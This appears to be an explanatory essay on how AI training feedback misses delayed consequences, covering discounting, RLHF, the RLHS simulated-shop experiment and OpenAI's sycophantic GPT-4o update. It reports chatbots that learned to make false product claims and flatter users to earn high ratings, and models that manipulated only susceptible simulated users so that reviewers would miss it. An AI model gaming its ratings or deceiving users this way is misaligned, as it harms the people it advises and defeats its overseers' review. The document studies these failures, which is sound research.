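# Delayed consequences that AI training feedback does not see

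## What feedback in AI training can see, and when

Developers train AI systems on feedback, which is a rating, score or test result that records how good an output seemed. A training algorithm uses this feedback to make similar outputs more or less common. Feedback usually arrives within seconds of the output, or within days at most, but the output's effects often take far longer to appear. A treatment plan, loan, fishing quota, lesson or piece of software can look fine to the person who accepts it and turn out badly months or years later.

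Suppose a student asks an AI shopping assistant for a laptop that will last through a four-year degree. The assistant enthusiastically recommends a cheap model, and the student gives the conversation five stars. A year later the laptop can't run the software the course requires, and the student has to buy another one. The training data includes the five-star rating but not the second purchase. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) begin *RLHS* with nearly the same case, in which a customer likes optimistic advice at first and later regrets the purchase. They argue that training on human ratings relies mostly on immediate assessments of isolated conversations.

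### Reward and where it comes from

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that train a system by making actions followed by high reward more likely. At each step, the system observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that may be zero. An episode is one bounded run of a task, such as a game of chess, and the system has received all of the run's reward by the end.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), defines these terms for language models. The state is the prompt plus the text the model has produced so far. An action is the choice of the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The episode is the whole response, which ends when the model emits an end marker or reaches a length limit. Typically every step earns zero reward except the last, when the response receives a single score.

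What an AI system learns depends partly on where its designers end each episode. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, describes an agent that can each day either take 1 unit of reward for itself or pass 10 units to the next day's agent. If each day is its own episode, simple reinforcement learning algorithms teach the agent to take the 1 unit, because the 10 units would count toward the next episode's total. Researchers have confirmed this result with small agents.

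The score itself can come from several places. In mathematics a program can compare the answer with a known one, and in coding it can run tests. Helpful advice has no such check, so developers learn a scoring rule from people. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices, typically with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a person prefers response A to response B depends on the gap between their scores:

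$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If responses A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts that annotators will prefer each one half the time, and if A scores 1 point higher, it predicts that they will prefer A about 73% of the time. The language model then trains against the reward model, which can score far more responses than people could read. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some developers have another language model make the comparisons instead of annotators, which saves money but doesn't change when the feedback is given.

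The timing of feedback matters because the reward model learned what annotators preferred just after reading, and its later scores all reflect that preference. If they liked confident laptop advice, the model keeps scoring it highly. The score is a proxy, which developers measure and reward in place of the outcome that matters.

### Discounting

When rewards arrive at many different steps, the algorithm needs a rule for adding them up. The usual one is the discounted return:

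$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that directly follows the action taken at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$. Only the next reward counts when $\gamma = 0$, and all rewards count equally when $\gamma = 1$.

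*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses the geometric series to show that a system earning the same reward $R$ at every step forever has a return of $R/(1-\gamma)$. Counting $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps at full weight and nothing afterwards gives the same total, so practitioners use $1/(1-\gamma)$ as a rule of thumb for the length of the horizon and call it the effective horizon. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 100 steps.

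With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%, of its value. Suppose an action earns 50 now and causes a loss of 50 five hundred steps later. The undiscounted sum is zero, but the discounted return is about 49.7, and an algorithm that maximises it will favour the action almost as strongly as if the loss did not exist.

Rewards past the effective horizon still carry some weight. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the first 100 steps hold only about 63% of the total. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis, gives an exact alternative in which the horizon is $\log \varepsilon / \log \gamma$ steps, rounded up, where $\varepsilon$ is the small fraction of the weight one chooses to neglect. Neglecting 1% at $\gamma = 0.99$ gives 459 steps. Under either definition, rewards well past the horizon carry little weight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning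 for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), a study of agents that tune another algorithm's settings, suggests this is why its agents did well on small problems but failed badly on large ones, where episodes ran far longer than the horizon.

Lengthening an agent's horizon can make its choices worse before it makes them better. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a fork in which one branch gives rewards of 0, 50 and −50 in turn, for a return of $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$. That return is zero at $\gamma = 0$, rises to 12.5 at $\gamma = 0.5$ and falls back to zero at $\gamma = 1$. If the other branch gives a certain reward of 5 immediately, the agent takes the branch with the loss for any $\gamma$ between about 0.11 and 0.89, and avoids it at either extreme. As a very short horizon lengthens, the agent gives weight to the gain before it gives much weight to the loss.

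The horizon is also counted in decision steps, so its length in real time depends on how often the system decides. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a system that decides once a day looks about three months ahead, and one that decides once a second looks less than two minutes ahead. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode* (2026), which trains a controller for an experimental type of engine, fixes the time window first and derives $\gamma$ from it. With a short interval between decisions, the same window contains many more of them, which makes it harder to work out which ones led to a result. Covering a year at one decision per second would take a $\gamma$ of about 0.99999997.

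Engineers can lengthen horizons considerably when experience is easy to generate. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how OpenAI trained agents to play a multiplayer video game. Each step covers 0.133 seconds of play, and $\gamma = 0.9993$ gives a horizon of about three minutes. When the team resumed training with horizons of up to 6 to 12 minutes, the agents won more often, with diminishing returns at the longest horizons. A game can run repeatedly inside a computer with every reward recorded, but laptop ownership can be repeated this way only in a rough simulation.

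Language-model training, by contrast, mostly skips discounting. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all frameworks set $\gamma = 1$. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, point out that most of the older theory assumes a value below 1 and so doesn't cover this practice. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) compares two common algorithms. PPO, an older general-purpose method, typically uses around 0.99, while GRPO, which came out of language-model training, implicitly uses 1. With $\gamma = 1$, every token in a long answer gets full credit for the final score. Training still misses late consequences because they happen after the episode ends. The sum for the laptop conversation has no term for the second purchase, so changing $\gamma$ can't make that purchase count.

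### The evaluation horizon and the optimisation horizon

Training can be short-sighted in two ways, through a short evaluation horizon or a short optimisation horizon. The evaluation horizon is the latest time at which events can still affect the feedback an action receives. The optimisation horizon is how far ahead the training algorithm credits an action with later reward.

When a language model writes a 5,000-token answer, its optimisation horizon is the whole answer, because even the first token is credited with the final score. Its evaluation horizon ends when the annotator rates the answer. A bank could instead train a lending model with an evaluation horizon of two years and an optimisation horizon of a single decision. It would wait two years to see whether each borrower repaid, then score each approval only on that loan's repayment, with no credit for the approval's effects on later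 decisions.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, expresses the difference on the optimisation side as two objectives. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximises the immediate reward plus the expected (possibly discounted) sum of later rewards. The myopic version maximises only the immediate reward, which amounts to setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0. To keep the myopic system useful, the paper adds an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later, and this forecast must not depend on what actually happened. The method keeps both the optimisation and evaluation horizons short and relies on people to judge later effects. Liang and colleagues instead lengthen the evaluation horizon by showing raters a simulated outcome before they rate.

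The two horizons also interact. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models a recommender system that can show a user clickbait, which raises engagement now but erodes the user's trust later. With an optimisation horizon of one step, the optimal policy is always to show clickbait. With a longer horizon it isn't, but only because the user's later disappointment lowers the reward. If nobody measured engagement after the first day, a longer optimisation horizon would change nothing.

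### Three gaps

The most obvious gap is that the rating comes before the outcome. Such a rating, called foresight feedback, depends on the rater's prediction of what will follow. *Scheming AIs* considers a rater who predicts, right after an action, how many gold coins it will eventually bring in, and rewards it accordingly. If the prediction is perfect, training can change the system in the same way as if it had waited for the coins, so the harm is only as large as the error in the prediction. But according to Liang and colleagues, the system's own output can cause that error. Glowing advice raises the rating partly by making the rater's prediction more optimistic, and training then rewards the system for this effect. With hindsight feedback, the rater has already seen the outcome, so the system can't raise its rating this way.

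Sometimes the outcome comes after training has ended. *Scheming AIs* gives the example of a training run that lasts from the start of January to the start of July. Nothing that happens more than six months after an action can affect how that run changes the model, because training has ended by then. Even a clear complaint in August won't change the model unless the developer trains it again. If the developer keeps updating the model on its conversations with users after release, later outcomes can still change it after a delay, which is a much smaller problem.

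An outcome can also arrive in time but be impossible to trace to an action. Suppose the student's grades fall in the second year. Over those months the assistant advised on the laptop, two course choices, a budget and a part-time job, and the student also moved house and fell ill. Working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later result is called the credit assignment problem. Within one episode, an algorithm can at least spread the reward over a complete record of the steps, but the record of a year of someone's life has many gaps, and most of the causes have nothing to do with the AI system. Waiting longer doesn't help, and neither does retraining, since the developer would not know what to train against.

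### The claim that human review catches perverse outcomes

A common reply to all this is that developers review results during training, and that they notice and correct reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward through behaviour that nobody wanted. Farquhar and colleagues say that developers currently handle most reward hacking by "patching", which means noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward so that the behaviour no longer earns it.

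Immediate feedback is useful because most bad results show at once. Yang and colleagues describe a well-known case in which an agent in a boat-racing game received reward for collecting items as well as for winning. It circled a small area, picking up the same items, and never did what its designers intended. Anyone who watched for a minute would see the problem. Code that doesn't run, a wrong sum and an insult to the user are also easy to spot.

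Reviewers also know a lot about likely outcomes from past cases. A cardiologist who rates medical advice today draws on decades of patients whose treatment has already ended well or badly. After a model's release, a company can also spend months studying its effects, using far more time and money than it could ever spend on each rating, and then use the findings to retrain the model or withdraw it. If the harm is mild and reversible, finding it a year late may be good enough.

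The objection is that a review covers only what has happened by the time of the review. Someone who reads the laptop conversation the week it took place sees a polite, fluent, specific answer. A careful reader might look up the machine's specifications and see trouble coming, but that reader is relying on a forecast. If the forecast is wrong, adding reviewers doesn't help much, because there is nothing yet for them to find. Farquhar and colleagues make a related point, that patching works only if the overseer can detect the bad behaviour. They have in mind strategies too clever for people to follow, but delay can prevent detection even when the behaviour is simple.

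Later measurement can catch delayed consequences, but someone has to decide in advance what to record, keep recording it, and have a comparison that separates the system's effect from everything else that changed in the meantime. The results also have to arrive in time to be useful. If a developer replaces its model every few months, a one-year study will describe a model that people no longer use, while its successors may have been trained on the same kind of immediate ratings. How often this leaves serious harm uncorrected depends on how much of the harm appears late and whether anyone is still measuring when it does.

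## An assistant trained on ratings given before the outcome is known

Liang and colleagues tested the laptop problem in a controlled experiment, first described in January 2025 and published in July 2026 in a volume of the ACL conference on computational linguistics. They built a simulated shop and trained chatbots to advise its customers. Some chatbots learned from customers' judgements of the advice made right after the purchase, and others from judgements made after the customer had found out whether the product was any good.

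### The simulated shop

Each conversation concerns three products, A, B and C. The chatbot's instructions list the price and features of each. The customer sees the prices in some scenarios but never sees the features, and has to ask the chatbot about those. Every customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and some also want the cheapest product that meets it. After the conversation the customer buys one of the products or leaves.

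The team generated the products from a grid of attributes. A television has eight, including resolution, refresh rate and screen size. For each attribute, the listing gives a good version, a bad version or nothing, which makes $3^8 = 6{,}561$ possible listings for each kind of product. Prices come from a high, middle or low band. Several of the false claims in the paper's sample dialogues are about attributes the listing leaves unspecified.

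The other two settings, restaurants and online courses, have the same structure. A diner might need fresh fish or outdoor seating, and a student might need a certificate or long access to the materials. According to the published abstract, hindsight training substantially improved the advice in all three settings. The detailed figures below are for the shop setting.

The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two fairly small open models from Meta. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, played the customer throughout training. It talked to the chatbot, reasoned in writing about which product to buy, and made the purchase. It then compared its visits to two stores and picked the one whose service it found more satisfactory. The team used pairs of stores because real shoppers tend to judge a service against earlier experiences. They collected 11,000 comparisons for each chatbot, using 10,000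 for training and 1,000 for validation.

In the immediate-feedback condition, the simulated customer compares the stores right after choosing what to buy. With partial hindsight, it first learns part of the outcome, such as whether the product it bought has the required feature. With oracle hindsight, it first learns the full outcome. Liang and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) because the outcome shown to the judge is simulated.

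They used each kind of feedback with more than one training algorithm. PPO trains the chatbot against a reward model. DPO and a similar method, SimPO, skip that model and adjust the chatbot directly to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely.

### What a purchase is worth

The team needed a measure of how well customers did that didn't depend on anyone's satisfaction. They defined true utility as

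$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product lacks the required feature} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable product}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{if the product is suitable and price matters} \end{cases}$$

If the customer has no price preference, any suitable product scores 1.

In one of the sample dialogues, the customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Options A and C both have 8K and cost \$1,860 and \$1,438 respectively. Option B costs \$1,010, but its resolution is unspecified. Buying C scores $1438/1438 = 1$. Buying A scores $1438/1860 \approx 0.77$, because the customer gets the right feature but overpays. Leaving without buying scores 0, and buying B scores −1 if an unconfirmed feature counts as missing.

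The chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that television B had 8K resolution and was the cheapest choice, and the customer bought it. At that moment the customer appeared to have saved \$428 on the right television and had good reason to rate the service highly. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended television C.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues formalise the difference between foresight and hindsight feedback by writing $z$ for the customer's state of mind at the end of the conversation, including their beliefs about the products, and $s$ for the facts. $EU(s, z)$ is the utility that a customer in state $z$ would get on average, over the period that counts, if the facts were $s$. The foresight value is

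$$\overrightarrow{V}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

where $b(\cdot \mid z)$ is the probability that the customer assigns to each possible state of the facts. The expected hindsight value is

$$\overleftarrow{V}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

where $P^W$ comes from a world model, a separate model that simulates how things turn out. The formulas differ only in the source of $s$. The customer's beliefs supply it in the foresight value, and the chatbot has just spent a conversation shaping those beliefs.

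Suppose a customer who doesn't care about price is about to buy option B. The chatbot has said that B has 8K resolution, and the customer is now 95% sure of it. The foresight value is $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-1) = 0.90$. The world model does not take the conversation as input, and it assigns a 20% chance of 8K to a television at that price, so the hindsight value is $0.20 \times 1 + 0.80 \times (-1) = -0.60$. A more confident answer from the chatbot would push the foresight value closer to 1 without changing the hindsight value.

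The conversation can still affect the hindsight value by changing what the customer does. If the chatbot persuades the customer to buy C, the hindsight value rises, which is what good advice should achieve. This only works if the world model's simulation doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so the team suggests leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. MONA, the DeepMind method, is also designed to protect the forecast, but relies on an overseer to make it.

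The team concludes that the world model can be inaccurate without giving the chatbot any incentive to manipulate it. That is true, but training can still teach the chatbot to exploit a fixed error in the world model. If the model wrongly predicts that cheap televisions will last ten years, a chatbot that steers customers towards them will get better judgements, and training will reinforce the steering. The error doesn't depend on how the chatbot words its answer, but it does depend on which product the customer buys, which the answer influences.

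The paper also has a theorem about how far ahead the simulation must run. If rewards lie between $\underline{r}$ and $\bar{r}$ and the simulation covers $N$ steps after the conversation, the estimated difference in utility between two chatbots is wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r} - \underline{r})}{1 - \gamma}$$

This bound shrinks exponentially as $N$ grows, but it can start out very large. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the true difference could be as much as 200. Simulating 100 steps leaves a possible error of about 72, and simulating 1,000 steps reduces it to less than 0.01. At one step a day, 1,000 steps is nearly three years. The bound covers only the consequences after the simulation stops, so it does not account for errors in the simulated steps.

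### Satisfaction rose while utility fell

During training on immediate feedback, the simulated customers' satisfaction climbed steadily and their true utility dropped. The first version of the paper by Liang and colleagues gives the final averages for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled from the usual 1 to 5 so that it runs from −1 to 1:

| Feedback used in training | PPO: rating | PPO: utility | DPO: rating | DPO: utility | SimPO: rating | SimPO: utility |
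|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 | 0.95 | −0.51 | 0.94 | −0.49 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.23 | not reported | not reported |

A rating of 0.97 on this scale is about 4.9 stars out of 5. An unsuitable purchase scores −1 and nothing else scores below 0, so an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought something without the one feature they needed. Buying nothing scores 0, so on average these customers would have been better off not buying anything.

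PPO produced worse advice than DPO under immediate feedback, and the difference was statistically significant. A likely reason is that DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while PPO keeps generating new answers and moving towards the ones the reward model scores highly. This gives PPO more opportunities to find answers that the reward model overrates.

Hindsight made utility positive under every algorithm, with values of 0.16 to 0.24. The maximum is 1, but in some scenarios no product is suitable and the best possible score is 0. Partial hindsight did nearly as well as oracle hindsight, which Liang and colleagues take as evidence that the main problem is people mispredicting consequences rather than lacking information about the products.

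One cause of the remaining gap between partial and oracle hindsight is that customers with partial hindsight learn only about the option they chose. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had them for \$950 and option B had them for \$770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight told the customer that only A qualified, and the customer bought it, for a utility of $770/950 \approx 0.81$. The customer has no reason to mark this answer down, because the dishwasher does have adjustable racks and they never find out that another one was \$180 cheaper. People outside a simulation are usually in the same position. For example, a patient can see how their treatment worked out, but not how the alternative would have.

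The team also tested how good the world model had to be. When they replaced Llama-3.1-70B with the small assistant's own model, utility under PPO fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above −0.71. A crude simulator seems to be enough in this shop, but it is harder to tell how crude, because the two versions of the paper describe the simulation differently. In the first, Liang and colleagues write that the system gives the customer ground-truth information about the purchase. In the later one, they describe a world model simulating the outcome, but report the same utilities.

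### The test with real participants

The team then recruited 200 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person got one of ten shopping scenarios and a requirement the product had to meet. They chose questions from a short menu, read answers the chatbot had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose to keep or return the product.

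Half of the participants dealt with a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half with one trained on partial hindsight. Right after the purchase, the two chatbots got almost identical star ratings, 3.74 for immediate feedback and 3.69 for hindsight. Once the buyers knew what they had bought, the rating for the immediate-feedback chatbot fell to 2.65, while the other stayed at 3.71. Average true utility was −0.16 with the immediate-feedback chatbot and 0.43 with the hindsight one, and the regret rates were 64% and 23%. A company that compared the chatbots by their ratings at the end of the chat might therefore have released the worse one.

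The p-value of $4 \times 10^{-8}$ that Liang and colleagues report for the difference in utility overstates the evidence. It matches a test that treats the 100 people who used each chatbot as independent. But people in the same scenario read answers from the same pre-generated set, so the study compares the chatbots on only ten shopping problems. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback gave false information in 80% of them and the other in none. That is a large difference even for ten problems, though another ten might have produced different percentages.

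The delay in this study was also very short, with the median participant finishing in just under five minutes. Participants were assigned a requirement instead of having a need of their own, and they didn't have to live with the television.

### Effects outside the shop

Training on shopping conversations also affected the chatbots' results on unrelated tests. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a chatbot chooses a true answer over a false one, those trained on immediate feedback did worse than the original models, and those trained on hindsight feedback did better.

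HaluEval tests whether a model can tell if a text contains made-up content, and guessing scores about 50%. The original Llama-3-8B scored 57% on question answering, 58% on dialogue and 58% on summaries. After immediate-feedback training it scored 50%, 57% and 51%, and after hindsight training it scored 58%, 62% and 60%.

TrustLLM is a broader set of trustworthiness tests, and one of its tasks is to judge whether a given use of someone's private information is appropriate. The original model scored 0.615, the immediate-feedback version 0.603 and the hindsight version 0.664. GPT-4, a much larger OpenAI model, scored 0.634.

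These results suggest that rewarding false sales talk can weaken a model's accuracy well beyond sales, since the model lost nearly all its ability to spot invented answers. The evidence that hindsight helps in general is weaker, because most of its gains over the original model are between one and five percentage points and the results have no error bars.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some support for the harmful effect. It measures indifference to truth in language models and reports that training on human preferences systematically increases it. But it's only a partial replication, because the study took its fine-tuned Llama models from the shop experiment. It shows that other measures pick up the problem in those models, but not that a new training run, by a different team with different customers, would produce it.

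### Language models as customers and judges

The paper calls the immediate-feedback condition RLHF, but all the comparisons came from Llama-3.1-70B rather than people. To check this substitute, Liang and colleagues gave ten of the training scenarios to people, 30 for each scenario. The model's preferred store matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time.

Ten scenarios are too few to establish close agreement, since a judge that sided with the majority only 80% of the time would still match all ten about once in nine attempts. Taking the majority also hides how many people disagreed. The team acknowledges that people differ in preferences, expertise and risk tolerance, so the same outcome can be good for one person and bad for another, and suggests simulating outcomes for individual users.

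That would require simulated people who behave like particular real ones. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) addresses the problem that a description of a user can look reasonable and still leave out what is needed to reproduce the user's behaviour. Its method is to run simulated conversations from the description, have a judge compare them with the user's real conversation, and rewrite the description where the two differ. This works when there is a real conversation to compare against, but a developer who wants to simulate how the same person will feel about the advice a year later usually doesn't have one from that later date.

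### The missing fact was already in the table

The biggest limit of the experiment is that the chatbot's instructions fix in advance most of the facts the customer needs. Anyone with the product table could have caught the lie about option B in seconds. So the experiment shows what happens when judges lack a fact that somebody else already has. Delayed consequences in medicine or ecology are a harder problem, because nobody has the relevant fact when the advice is given.

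This also weakens the team's argument that the main problem is misprediction rather than missing information. In the shop, the customer mispredicts because information is missing, so the experiment can't really separate the two.

Simulated hindsight also works well outside shopping when the outcome is easy to find out. Liang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for code to fit a curve to some data. One program's curve passes through every point and another's misses a few, and a rater may prefer the perfect fit without realising that it will do badly on new data. Running both programs on new data before asking for a rating solves this. Because the simulation is a real test of the programs, the rater doesn't need to be an expert.

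No immediate test exists for a drug's effect after five years or a fishing quota's effect after ten, so hindsight simulation uses a world model to predict the outcome and shows that prediction to the judges. This replaces the rater's forecast with the model's, which is still an improvement because the advice being judged can't inflate the model's forecast by sounding confident. But if the world model learned from records that contain no trace of some side effect, no simulated patient will have it, and the judges will approve the treatment as confidently as if they had seen the real outcome.

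The team expects the method to improve as AI systems get better at prediction. That seems right for consequences that resemble past ones, such as whether a cheap laptop can run demanding software. It is less convincing for consequences of the AI system's own widespread use, since there is no earlier period in which people took its advice.

Some effects come from repeated use, which the shop example leaves out because each customer buys once. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) gives the example of flattering reassurance that comforts someone today but, with repeated use, weakens their ability to reflect or resolve conflicts. Methods that replace human preferences with written principles don't fix this, because they still mostly judge one output at a time. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to serve users' well-being, holds that ratings of single sessions favour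 agreement and smooth conversation even when some disagreement would help the person more. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o raised this worry about a product with real users.

### Training on outcomes that really happen

Researchers have also looked for ways to use real outcomes instead of simulated ones. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) has an AI agent predict whether its own action will succeed, using only what it knows when it acts. The method then weights each training case according to whether the prediction matched the actual result. This works only if the result arrives while training is still going on.

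*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) trains a model to predict several things that real users later do, each after a known delay. Predicting them separately lets the developer notice when the system is increasing one behaviour at the expense of another, which a single satisfaction score would not show. The model can forecast only as far ahead as the longest delay in the developer's records.

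The most direct approach is to ask people again later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes collecting judgements over time, partly because people may learn something important only by following the advice. In the shop, the immediate-feedback chatbot's rating fell by more than a point when buyers were asked again after learning what they had bought. Over months the answers would be harder to interpret, because the assistant may have influenced the people giving them by then.

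## OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained the failure in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, on 2 May, the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, and finished the next day. OpenAI spent the weekend monitoring early usage, user feedback and internal signals, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According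 to OpenAI, the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

### The new reward signal

OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models on several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight, and the weights determine what the model learns when the signals conflict. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A user who presses one just after reading a reply is giving foresight feedback, because they have not yet seen the results of following the advice.

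A made-up example shows how an extra signal can reverse what a model learns. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the weight, the frank reply scores higher overall, at 0.77 to 0.63. If it has 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. The order reverses when the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight, even though the main signal's scores stay the same.

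OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Besides the thumbs signal, the changes involved fresher data and memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company called this an early assessment, and neither post describes a training run that left out only the thumbs signal, so it's uncertain how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal.

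The risk was known before the update. In 2024 Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive those users to get good ratings. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else, so a reviewer reading a random sample of conversations would have seen little wrong. Shortly before the GPT-4o update, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), several of them at OpenAI, cited this work in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* as evidence that an AI system may exploit people's social responses to raise its ratings.

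### Why the tests before release looked good

OpenAI ran four main kinds of check on an update before release. It tested the model on fixed sets of questions in offline evaluations, and experienced staff spent time talking to the model. Safety evaluations mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing the results with those for the old one.

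The offline evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. The company was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, where a model imitates the user, but had not yet made this research part of its release process.

The A/B tests also looked good. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage. These results should have been less reassuring, because training had just pushed the model towards replies that earn a thumbs-up. Good ratings were therefore expected whether or not the replies were good for users.

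Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh vague doubts from a few people against good results from evaluations and users. It released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI noticed the fault and began the rollback within three days of completing the release, which gives some support to developers who say that human review catches perverse results. But review before release had also turned up a warning, which the company overrode because users liked the model. The correction was quick largely because heavy flattery is easy to see in a single reply. A milder drift towards agreement might have passed the same tests without ever becoming obvious enough to reverse.

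### Effects that build up over weeks

Someone who reads one reply can't tell whether a daily user is becoming dependent on the model or withdrawing from friends. Researchers have to follow the same people over time to find out.

Before the update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had run a four-week study of how chatbot use affects people. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT, including text and voice, and to different instructions for using it. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The assigned conditions had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, but this doesn't show that the chatbot harmed them, because lonely people may use chatbots more.

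Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the trial when they analysed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations with automated classifiers and surveyed over 4,000 users. The heaviest users showed more signs of dependence, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. They also report that voice users in the trial had better well-being after controlling for time spent, but this comparison is weaker than a randomised one because participants chose how long to talk.

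The trial's null result doesn't rule out an effect of using a chatbot compared with not using one, because all the participants used ChatGPT. The trial also divided fewer than 1,000 people among several conditions, so it could easily have missed an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a more precise null result for chatbots that sought a relationship with the user. After a month, the estimated effect of this behaviour was 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 on social health (−0.02 to 0.10). People felt better at first, but the benefit shrank with repeated conversations. People who had emotional conversations also had relatively worse emotional health, but only after sustained use. Ratings from the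 first few sessions would have missed both the shrinking benefit and this later difference.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from a trial in France. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a randomly chosen group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The daily conversations increased loneliness and depressive feelings, reduced life satisfaction, and led people to eat more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in the Fortune article *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the chatbot group rated their conversations as more pleasant than the control group did. A developer who trained on ratings of each conversation would therefore have rewarded the habit that made people lonelier. However,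 the trial tested personal conversations that people had agreed to hold every day, and most use of ChatGPT is for practical tasks.

Results also depend on who uses the chatbot and what they would otherwise be doing. In a trial with first-year university students, daily texting with a chatbot designed as an ideal friend did not reduce loneliness, but texting with a randomly chosen fellow student did. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, notes in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) that students have many chances to meet people, and that chatbots might help more isolated people, such as the elderly. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness.

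Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied ordinary use by paying 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, with a browser extension blocking access. About 84% used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Those who stopped for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group, equivalent to moving an average participant from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also saw more people in person, and some described asking relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from the chatbot. Their emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly.

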